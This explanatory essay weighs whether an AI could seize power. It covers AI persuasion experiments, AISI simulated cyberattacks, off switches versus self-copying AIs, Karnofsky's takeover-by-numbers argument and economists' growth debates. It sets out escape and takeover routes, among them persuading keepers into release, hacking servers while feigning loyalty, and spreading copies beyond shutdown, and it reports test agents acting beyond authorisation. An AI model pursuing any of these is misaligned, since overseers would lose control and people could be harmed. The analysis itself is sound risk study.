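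AI already has a clear advantage in speed and cost. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen says a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. But rivals can buy the same advantage. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, hedge funds are already customers, and the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government. This is much like the world Barak and Edelman described, in which people use short-term AI to keep up.

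A strategist also has to know what will happen *if* she acts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. In late 2026, the institute's experts thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. They are now using Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Researchers can't replay real events this way, and they have hardly been able to check AI forecasts over several years, because capable AI forecasters are too new.

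Some evidence suggests that AI can choose well in simple contests. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites work by Allen and McDonald in which language models outperformed human decision-makers in stylised strategic simulations. Those simulations had well-defined payoffs, whereas people in a real coalition may disagree about what they want, hide it or change their minds.

### Cats and emus

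Barak and Edelman spend only a few lines on social manipulation. Superior intelligence can be little help in persuading a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had made the point at greater length in a 2016 talk, *The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could spend his career studying feline psychology and still be unable to talk an unwilling cat into the box. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was paralysed, because an AI on a server would have no body and would likewise have to get what it wanted by talking. Albert Einstein could have picked the cat up, but he would have been relying on muscle, and the cat might have fought hard. Cegłowski's third example was the Australian army's campaign against emus in the 1930s. The soldiers had vehicles and machine guns, but the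 birds scattered and the army gave up.

These examples show that intelligence does not guarantee obedience from others, but they are poor models of people facing an AI. People, unlike cats, understand arguments, promises and threats, and language models learn from an enormous record of how people use them. The emus survived because Australia had little reason to keep fighting them, whereas human hunters in New Zealand drove the moa, another large flightless bird, to extinction.

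People do get cats to the vet, but they do it by owning the house, the food, the carrier and the car, and hardly ever by persuading the cat. The cat example is therefore best read as an argument about resources. An AI that controlled people's food and doors would not need to persuade them, but one that could only talk to people at first would have to persuade someone before it could do anything else.

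### AI against expert human persuaders

The best evidence on how well an AI can persuade people comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

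The human persuaders included winners of a tournament among 1,154 online workers, fundraisers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best-performing experts could win £1,000. The table gives shifts in opinion in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift relative to the comparison group | AI's lead over them |
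|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues seven days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | About three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with the AI as a model | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. No individual human persuader reliably beat the AI.

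The AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information.

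This is a large advantage but an unusual kind of superpower, because it does not suggest that the AI understands the human mind in a way people don't, and part of it depended on the setting. The people being persuaded had agreed to take part and heard nobody argue the other side, while the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced negotiators, politicians or trusted friends might do better than the experts they tested.

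In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person relative to the comparison group, and an AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not greatly surpass trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The result is some evidence against their prediction, though giving a few pence to a good cause is a small sacrifice.

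Most of the persuasive effect faded with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

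### From a changed opinion to control of an organisation

Changing people's minds temporarily is enough for some goals but not others. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI talks its keepers into releasing it. That takes a single act by very few people, and it doesn't matter if they regret it the next day. To rule a country, an AI would need millions of people to keep cooperating for years.

Repeated conversations might sustain the effect. If each effect faded at a steady rate to about 15 per cent of its original size after ten months, and a new conversation every month merely restored it, the shift in opinion would stay between about 11 and 13 points. If the effects added up in full, the shift would eventually stay above 60 points. The lower range is probably closer to the truth, because people have less to learn from arguments they have already heard, but Hackenburg and colleagues list this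 among the questions that still need research.

An organisation's rules matter as much as the persuader's skill. Suppose all nine members of a board oppose a proposal, and an AI has a 48 per cent chance of converting each of them, as in the experiment. If they decide independently, the AI wins a majority about 45 per cent of the time. A human persuader with a 29 per cent chance per member, the middle of the human range, wins one about 9 per cent of the time. But if the rules require all nine to agree, the AI's chance falls to about one in 740. Real board members would also be harder to persuade to give up control of their organisation than survey participants were to change their minds on a policy question.

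Board members also influence one another's decisions. A member persuaded by the AI may recruit others. But a member who discovers that the AI told her one thing and a colleague the opposite can warn everyone, and the board can then cut off the AI's access. In the experiments, participants talked to one persuader at a time and had no colleagues to consult, so the results do not measure how well an AI would do against a group whose members can compare what they were told and punish deception.

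People could also decide in advance not to act on an AI's arguments, however convincing. Cegłowski describes how the blogger Scott Alexander read a series of contradictory alternative histories, found each one persuasive and concluded that he could not trust his own judgement about them. Cegłowski uses this as a reason to distrust clever arguments for superintelligence, but the same distrust is also a defence against a persuasive AI. Such a policy may be difficult to maintain. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not so far been found to make them less persuasive, and an organisation that ignored all its AI's arguments would lose much of the AI's benefit.

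An AI can hold thousands of conversations at once, while a canvasser needs a whole career to hold 10,000. Its reach is still limited, because platforms can block accounts and few people will discuss policy with a stranger for 14 minutes unless someone pays them. Opponents can also deploy their own persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if both sides have equally good systems, the advantage may pass to the companies that supply them, which can decide what positions their models will argue for. That would be a considerable concentration of power, but humans would hold it. According to a reply to Cegłowski that MIRI published, his main concern is similar, namely the many ways people could misuse AI in the near term.

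## Hacking and dependence on machines that people run

Hacking could give an AI resources that nobody had agreed to provide. It is therefore the most direct answer to Pinker's claim in Popular Science that an AI that tried to seize power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation.

Pinker's example is HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which the astronaut Dave disables with a screwdriver. He does not mention that HAL has by then killed the rest of the crew. HAL could do this because its builders had given it control of the life support and the small craft outside the ship. A person can stop a computer, but perhaps only after it has done great harm.

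"Cooperation" can also mean either deliberate help or unknowing support. A clerk who sends money to an AI because she wants it to succeed is cooperating in the ordinary sense. A power company that supplies a data centre usually doesn't know what programs run there, yet the AI needs the company at least as much as it needs the clerk. People whose work an AI depends on can veto its plans only if they know what they are supporting and can stop.

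### Computers, electricity and hands

An AI that lost its operators' support would still depend on people for computer access, electricity, hardware and physical work.

Of the superpowers, hacking would most reduce an AI's need to be given access to computers. An intruder can run programs on other people's machines, read their messages and spend their money. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that computers increase the speed, scale and scope of hacking. He defines hacking more broadly than Bostrom does, including the use of tax loopholes and other unintended uses of rules. Software companies can often fix a flaw soon after they learn of it, but a legislature may take years to close a loophole. An AI that exploited company law might therefore keep its gains for longer than one that broke into a server.

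However, most hacked computers would be of little use for running the AI itself. The largest models run on groups of expensive chips with a lot of memory, and the owners of such machines have good reason to notice when somebody else is using them.

Hacking can redirect electricity and hardware but cannot produce them. A stolen cloud computing account comes with chips, power and cooling, which the company's staff maintain. But chips wear out, and replacements come from factories that need many people to run them. This dependence would hardly affect a plan that takes two weeks, but it could ruin one that takes ten years. An AI openly at war with its operators would also have to keep the power stations running without their help.

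An AI intruder can do physical work only through machines that already take commands from a computer. It might open a valve or steer a drone, but it could not replace a burnt-out transformer unless somebody had put a suitable robot there. Schneier distinguishes physical agency from autonomy and automation. A program that predicts which offenders will reoffend has no physical agency, because it only advises a judge, whereas a driverless car has some. Even a very successful hack may yield only information. When the Chinese military broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, it took personal details of 147 million people over four months. An AI could use such details to bribe or blackmail people into working for it, but it would depend on its skill at persuasion.

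Hacking is also better suited to stopping machines than to keeping them running. A few commands might black out a city, but keeping it supplied with power takes engineers, fuel deliveries and repairs. An AI could threaten a blackout to get its way, but carrying out the threat might cut off its own power. Such an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to rule anybody, which Sotala would call a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

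### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how far AI models can carry out a cyberattack by themselves. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one of its tests, an attack on a simulated company network named The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates it would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

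AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which centres on systems that control industrial equipment. The April version had failed to complete it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

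| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

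The two versions of Mythos Preview made only ten attempts each at The Last Ones, so the difference between them could be chance. The results on Zero Energy are much clearer. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive as saying he had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, an attacker could try a thousand networks for $168,000.

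The simulations were easier than real attacks. In The Last Ones, the testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, which had no active defenders. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Without alarms, a model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten will get in eventually if it keeps trying. If half of all failed attempts instead alerted defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever getting in would fall to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 46 per cent, however many times the model tried.

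Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of Windows' security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though they had no login details.

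According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on these threats, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

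An AI looking for money or spare computers may need to break into only some systems, because it can choose the weakest targets. But if it needs a particular system, such as a military command network, it has to beat that system's defences. Tests on real software and hardware suggest that some targets are still hard to hack. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 per cent of the challenges in the "hard" category and none in the "elite" one. Bostrom's hacking superpower means being far better than opposing security experts, and AISI's simulations did not include any.

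### Sabotage and off switches

Davis accepts that power grids and nuclear weapons would need protecting from a hostile AI, but says that they already need protecting from human saboteurs and that the two problems are not very different. He would also leave such systems under the control of conventional programs whose behaviour people understand very well.

The NCSC's advice partly supports him. Haigh says the tools to protect against conventional and AI-powered attacks already exist, and only the urgency is new. He now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. But systems that need protection may not have it. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes the NCSC's finding that energy and other critical sectors still use old systems that were never meant to be on the internet. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*,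 which announces its annual report, warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. ITPro says hostile states such as Russia or China would probably be behind them, in which case people would be using AI as a tool.

Davis also thinks it is easy to give a machine an off switch that it cannot block. Its builders could put a device inside it, out of its reach, that responds to a signal by cutting the power or, "if you want something more dramatic", setting off a small grenade. If the device takes no commands from the computer, skill at hacking won't help the computer disable it.

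Davis's off switch stops one machine, but a program can run on many. Suppose an AI has copied itself to 1,000 sites, and the authorities have a 99 per cent chance of finding and shutting down each copy. On average ten copies would survive, and the chance of catching them all would be about one in 23,000 if the searches were independent. The survivors might be harmless for a while, but they could spread again. The switch therefore works best before an AI escapes, or if people can find every copy.

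No single company can switch off a model that anyone can download. According to Help Net Security, Haigh expects such models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027. Davis concedes that a foolish or malicious person might build a superintelligence that controls its own off switch, and he would not object to restrictions that stopped AI research far short of human intelligence. Pinker advises against building a malevolent, tamper-proof computer, but this works only if everyone who could build one follows the advice.

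Pinker wrote in 2018 that no program had "made a move" towards taking over the lab. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that AI agents under test at several organisations, including AISI itself, acted on outside systems or people without authorisation that year. Pinker's remark was fair at the time, but nobody can now cite a clean record as evidence that AI systems will stay within bounds. The agents went beyond the tasks their operators set, which is still very different from trying to take over the lab.

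These cases also do not show that an AI can escape its dependence on people. The operators found out what had happened, and the agents were running on machines that the operators could turn off. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring. But the known cases are all ones that somebody discovered, so they cannot show how often an AI that was trying to hide would be caught.

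### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the danger does not depend on superpowers at all. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he takes Bostrom's list seriously but thinks that AIs with merely human abilities could also kill, enslave or confine everyone if there were enough of them. He leaves aside why they would want to. His argument needs five premises:

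1. An AI can do more or less any intellectual work that a person can do remotely from a computer.
2. Its makers can afford to run several hundred million copies.
3. The copies earn money and improve the software, so that their number grows into the billions.
4. The copies coordinate against people, and so do most of the AIs that people would use to stop them.
5. They secure some servers that people cannot shut down, and build up enough military force from there.

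Karnofsky estimates the number of copies by comparing the computation needed to train a model with the computation needed to run it. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that one copy uses 10¹⁴ per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to 300 million copies working for a year each. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, which is the central estimate in the report he draws on, there would be only 30 million copies. Karnofsky says that using all of that report's central estimates would give a higher number than his, but at a later date.

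Karnofsky's argument doesn't need superintelligent individuals, but it still leaves room for a superpower. A large enough group of ordinary minds could substantially out-produce the rest of civilisation, which is Bostrom's standard for the economic productivity superpower. Karnofsky thinks the AI copies he describes could end up with an economy at least as big as the human one. If they outgrew it by enough, they would have that superpower as a group.

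The copies have little trouble getting computers at first, because the company that trained the model supplies them. But the company can also switch those computers off. Karnofsky answers that the copies could find security holes in the company's servers and make it look as if they were still working for the company. AISI's results make the break-in more believable than it was in 2022, but they don't show that an AI could keep up the deception for months while engineers checked on its work.

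Karnofsky also considers a world in which people run very few AIs. One of them might hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit human allies and earn money to rent more machines. To outsiders, it could look like an ordinary investment firm.

Electricity is a bigger problem for a population of this size. If each copy used 100 watts, an invented figure, 300 million of them would need 30 gigawatts, roughly the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. Even a million copies would need 100 megawatts, about as much as 300,000 British homes use on average. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population could live in a small space, perhaps underground, but its power supply would be hard to hide. It is easier to imagine human allies openly owning a data centre that looks like any other. The power company would supply it until somebody discovered what it was for, and then the AIs would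 have to defend the site or its supply lines.

Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He is right that this would be alarming, but those people would have their own farms and power stations, and nobody on Earth could unplug them. The comparison assumes the independence that Pinker says an AI would lack.

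In Karnofsky's argument, AIs rely on human allies and robots for physical work. He expects companies to connect AIs to large numbers of robots, and perhaps weapons, because it will be profitable. People would then have removed most of the third kind of dependence, and the AIs would have little need to hack anything. If companies don't do this, hundreds of millions of AI copies working remotely would still have to persuade or pay people to guard the building and mend the cooling system. His conclusion therefore depends on how much physical work people automate as well as how many copies there are.

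People would also come to depend on the AIs. Karnofsky points out that people who shut down disloyal copies might then struggle to get any use out of their own servers. If AIs were by then running payments, food deliveries and hospitals, switching them all off could kill many people. A government might therefore hesitate to do so even if it knew about the threat and every off switch worked.

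## Economists on whether one AI project could outgrow everyone else

An AI that had to hire guards, buy chips and pay for electricity would need an income. A system with Bostrom's economic productivity superpower could out-produce the rest of civilisation, so it would have plenty of income. Economists have mostly asked how one project could become that productive while everyone else was also trying to grow.

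Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued with Yudkowsky since 2008 about whether one AI project could outgrow everyone else. In 2013 they published a book of their debate about "foom", a rapid and localised rise in one AI's intelligence as it repeatedly improves itself. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that "fast" means weeks or hours, not years or decades. The resulting system would be far more intelligent than anything else, and could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

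### Hanson's objection to a local explosion

Hanson restated his position in 2014, after reading Bostrom's book. He finds it plausible that machines will eventually do nearly every mental task better than people. But he does not believe in what he calls a local explosion. In that scenario, a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that a single person with ordinary tools can usually beat, and a few weeks later the machine can take over the world.

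His doubt comes from his view of intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. A mind does those tasks by combining many specialised parts, or modules. Evolution gave people a large stock of them, and programmers have spent about 70 years building libraries of software modules. To make a system much better at everything, somebody would have to improve thousands of modules, and most improvements are small and work only in particular settings. A team that finds a good one usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets the buyers build on the improvement.

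Hanson asks what would let one project innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Better software helps people write still better software, but it helps the project's competitors nearly as much. Secrecy would stop them from copying, but it would cost the project the revenue it needs to grow. Bostrom lists several advantages of digital minds over brains, and Hanson replies that all software shares them. Bostrom's graph of a takeoff shows humanity's combined ability as a flat line. Hanson takes this to mean that the project shares nothing and that everyone else's tools hardly improve in the meantime.

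Hanson compares Bostrom's readers to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in a city square until everyone bows down. Real industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in thousands of places. The analogy is a good reason not to treat a broad ability as a single object, but some powerful inventions, such as the atomic bomb, did come from one project. Hanson answers that a system able to innovate across the whole economy would need far more new parts than a bomb or a rocket, so a project the size of those that built them could not produce it.

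Hanson allows one exception. The first project to finish a brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular human brain, might make a sudden gain, because an emulation is not much use until it works almost perfectly. The project would be transferring ability from people to machines instead of inventing it. Language models also took much of their ability from people, through text, but even the clumsy early ones were useful enough to sell, which gave competitors warning.

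### Yudkowsky on when knowledge spreads

Hanson's objection depends on improvements spreading quickly, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, had already asked when that would happen. Even if knowledge helps people to produce more knowledge, the leading country does not keep moving further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was then growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3 per cent, since China could easily import what others had already worked out. By contrast, our ancestors kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees, because none of their useful mutations reached the chimpanzee gene pool. The dispute is partly about whether improvements would spread between AI projects, as knowledge spreads between countries, or stay within one project, as mutations stay within a species.

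Yudkowsky describes two extreme cases. In the local case, the few leading projects publish little, and their systems differ so much internally that one project's improvements are useless to the others. In the global case, many similar AIs trade improvements, and each earns more by selling an innovation than by keeping it, just as a novelist earns more by selling a book than by being its only reader. AIs that fall behind can catch up cheaply.

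Yudkowsky leans towards the local case, mainly because he expects AI to get very large returns from improving itself. To illustrate, he imagines a trick that brings superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology within five seconds of its discovery. No rival would find it in those five seconds, and the discoverer would gain more by using it than by selling it. He does not consider this plausible, but he thinks a seven-day lead could become a huge gap if progress sped up enough near the end. That follows if the returns are as large as he expects, which Hanson doubts. Yudkowsky also grants that open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their makers shared ideas. This and Hanson's arguments moved him significantly towards taking the global case seriously.

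Yudkowsky also argues that civilisation is easier to overtake than it looks. Most people are not scientists, scientists duplicate one another's work, and their brains did not evolve for the problems they study. By his figures, a brain performs very roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second, yet a chess program that ran on 2.8 billion a second, less than a millionth as many, played far better than Kasparov. He suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as humanity applies to the problems that matter.

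This now looks optimistic about cost. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in AI, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The total was more than half of 1 per cent of annual world output. Hanson's picture of a small project with a tiny share of the world's resources is also out of date. A leading AI project now starts large, so it has less growing to do, but it is also hard for governments and competitors to overlook.

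### What each side made of Go

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in 2017 about AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human Go players without learning from their games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) points out that it ran on four of Google's specialised chips and used a single neural network, with no features designed by hand. As he understands Hanson's view, accumulated human knowledge should have been a barrier to rapid gains, and no laboratory should have got far ahead without components from many other companies. Yet in about two years, computers went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far beyond the reach of human players, without any program rewriting itself.

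Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple tools that are superhuman at narrow tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Broad systems combine many tools in complicated ways, and their makers spend most of their effort managing the complexity. He did not expect one last simple tool to put its inventors ahead of everyone else.

Hanson also compared firms with countries. A firm can keep an invention secret and profit enormously from it, but a country contains so many firms that no single invention changes its output much. An AI that could do nearly all economically valuable mental work would cover a range of tasks as broad as a country's, so Hanson expected many teams to build it and share a lot with each other. He said he could change his mind if someone assembled data on software projects and found a kind of AI in which innovations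 were unusually large and general.

Language models have since supported part of each side's argument. One basic design, the transformer, works for a very wide range of tasks, so engineers did not have to write thousands of separate modules. But Google researchers published that design in 2017, and their competitors adopted it. The models also needed accumulated human writing to learn from, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human examples. A simple, general method may bring faster progress than Hanson expected without putting anyone far ahead, because simple methods are easy to copy.

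### How fast one project would have to grow

A project that produces 0.1 per cent of world output would have to grow about a thousandfold relative to the rest of the world economy to match it. If the rest grows by 3 per cent a year and the project doubles every year, the project's relative size rises each year by a factor of 2/1.03, or about 1.94. Matching the rest then takes ln 1,000 / ln 1.94, or just over ten years. If the project grows tenfold every year, it takes about three. The same formula gives the other times below.

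| Project's growth per year | Everyone else's growth per year | Years until the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 30 |
| 100% (doubling) | 3% | 10 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 3% | 3 |
| 100% | 50% | 24 |
| 100% | 90% | 135 |

The last two rows show what happens if the project's inventions spread. If the project doubles every year but others copy it well enough to grow by 90 per cent a year, it will take more than a century to catch up with them. To take over within four weeks just by growing as large as the rest of the world, the project would have to double about every three days.

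Leading AI companies have lately grown between twofold and tenfold a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*), which is about 0.06 per cent of a world economy of roughly $115 trillion. If revenue kept multiplying by 3.3 every year, as it did from 2024 to 2025, it would equal the rest of the world economy in a little over six years.

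That calculation treats revenue as output. National accounts measure a company's contribution by its value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other companies. An AI company that sold $70 billion of services and paid a hypothetical $50 billion for computing would add only $20 billion. The cloud company would have spent part of that $50 billion on chips, so adding up everyone's revenue counts the same chips several times. Annualising revenue also means assuming that it will stay at the level of a recent month or quarter all year. Revenue can also understate an AI's value, because it leaves out the benefit to people who use it free and the extra benefit to people who would have paid more.

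A large share of the world economy would not by itself give an AI control. A company's sales depend on customers who can stop buying. Walmart's yearly sales exceed the national output of many countries, but it governs none of them. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, says that even the most capable companies are a tiny part of the world economy and depend on it entirely. An AI that sold half the world's goods and services would still need the rest of the economy to want them. Money would help it gain control only if it could buy things that nobody could later take back, such as loyal armed forces or factories that needed no outside suppliers.

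### Whether things that improve themselves keep speeding up

Vinding supports his scepticism with a 2010 argument by Naam, who counted large technology companies as superintelligences that already improve themselves. Intel used computers to design faster chips, which made its computers better at designing the next ones. Yet Intel's and Google's growth slowed as they became larger. Naam concluded that positive feedback usually meets negative feedback, which slows it down.

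Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, is a recent exception to the rule that larger companies grow more slowly. Fortune reported in August 2026, in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, that Nvidia's sales had risen by 106 per cent in a year. But Nvidia doubled its sales because other companies bought its chips, many of them to compete with one another, and those companies grew alongside it.

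The economist Bryan Caplan is more sceptical than Hanson. In *My Superintelligence Skepticism* (first published by Econlib, 2013), he agrees that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, and give no one a dramatic first-mover advantage. But he is surprised that Hanson finds superintelligence plausible at all. He observes that clever adults do not become cleverer over time, even those who spend their lives studying intelligence: "If they can't do it, who can?" He adds that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off.

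Caplan's observation about clever people is true but weak evidence about software. Programmers can change a few connections in an AI, test the changes on a thousand copies and keep the best version, and in principle the AI can too, whereas a psychologist cannot do this with her own brain. Human groups have also become far more capable by improving their tools and methods, even though adults' IQs stay much the same.

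Caplan is probably right that self-improvement would level off, but, like Kelly's limit on intelligence, that plateau might be far above the human level. Caplan sums up his attitude as "I'll believe it when I see it." This is a sensible rule for most bold predictions, but it is less useful for an event that might leave nobody able to respond, and Yudkowsky claims that this is such an event.

### Bottlenecks in production

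Vinding thinks that even a million times as many programmers would soon run into shortages of hardware and energy. He writes elsewhere that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster. He adds that most machines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so no designer, however clever, could double their efficiency more than about twice.

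Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones put this kind of limit into a growth model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They start from the economist William Baumol's observation that when productivity rises quickly in one industry and slowly in another, the first industry's products become cheap and the second takes up a growing share of spending. Agriculture, for example, became enormously more productive, and its share of rich economies shrank to a few per cent. As a result, growth comes to depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

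A simple version of their model has two inputs, A and B, which matter equally. A could be work that AI does, and B work that it cannot do. How much A can make up for a shortage of B depends on the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0.5 means that if A becomes 1 per cent cheaper compared with B, producers increase their use of A relative to B by only 0.5 per cent. In that case:

output = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

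When A and B are both 1, output is 1. If A rises to 10 while B stays at 1, output rises to only 1.8. As A grows without limit, 0.5/A shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2. An unlimited supply of AI work would therefore at most double output. With B fixed at 1, this is the same formula as Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity, as the table below shows. B is 1 throughout. The last column gives the share of income that goes to the owners of A if many of them compete.

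| Elasticity of substitution | Output when A is 10 | Output when A is 1,000 | Highest possible output | Income share of A's owners when A is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 | 15% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit | 97% |

When AI work and a scarce input are poor substitutes for each other, abundant AI work becomes so cheap that its owners earn almost nothing, and nearly all the income goes to the owners of the scarce input. To get rich from AI in such an economy, someone would have to own the land, power stations or licences that everyone still needed. A company that controlled all the AI work could keep the price up by selling less of it, but not for long if a competitor had a similar system.

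Tyler Cowen, also an economist at George Mason, makes a less formal version of the argument in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). He expects government and other slow-moving parts of the economy to adopt AI late and use it badly, and to become a larger share of the economy as the rest becomes more efficient. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the limit would become how fast regulators approve drugs. Cowen treats intelligence as one input among many, and has guessed that AI might raise economic growth by about half a percentage point a year. An economy that grew by 2.5 instead of 2 per cent a year for 40 years would end up about 22 per cent richer, which is a large gain for ordinary people but far short of a takeoff.

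His examples mostly involve institutions that move slowly because people want them to or have not bothered to change them. These institutions would slow down an AI company that obeys the law. An AI system trying to seize control would not wait for a regulator to approve a drug, though the drug would still have to work.

### Whether AI could supply the scarce input as well

The ceiling in the model exists only while B stays fixed. If AI and robots learned to do B's work too, both inputs could rise to 10, and so would output. Aghion and his co-authors find that growth accelerates without limit in some versions of their model where machines take over every task. Their paper is therefore evidence for bottlenecks only if there is some essential work that machines remain unable to do.

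Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at Epoch AI, ask in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) whether AI that could replace human labour broadly might make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or around 30 per cent a year. With twice as many workers and machines, an economy can produce about twice as much using the methods it already has. Some of the extra workers will also discover better methods, so output more than doubles. Human populations cannot keep this going, because people take about 20 years to grow up and richer societies have tended to have fewer children. If AIs can do the work, an economy can spend its extra output on chips and add more workers within months.

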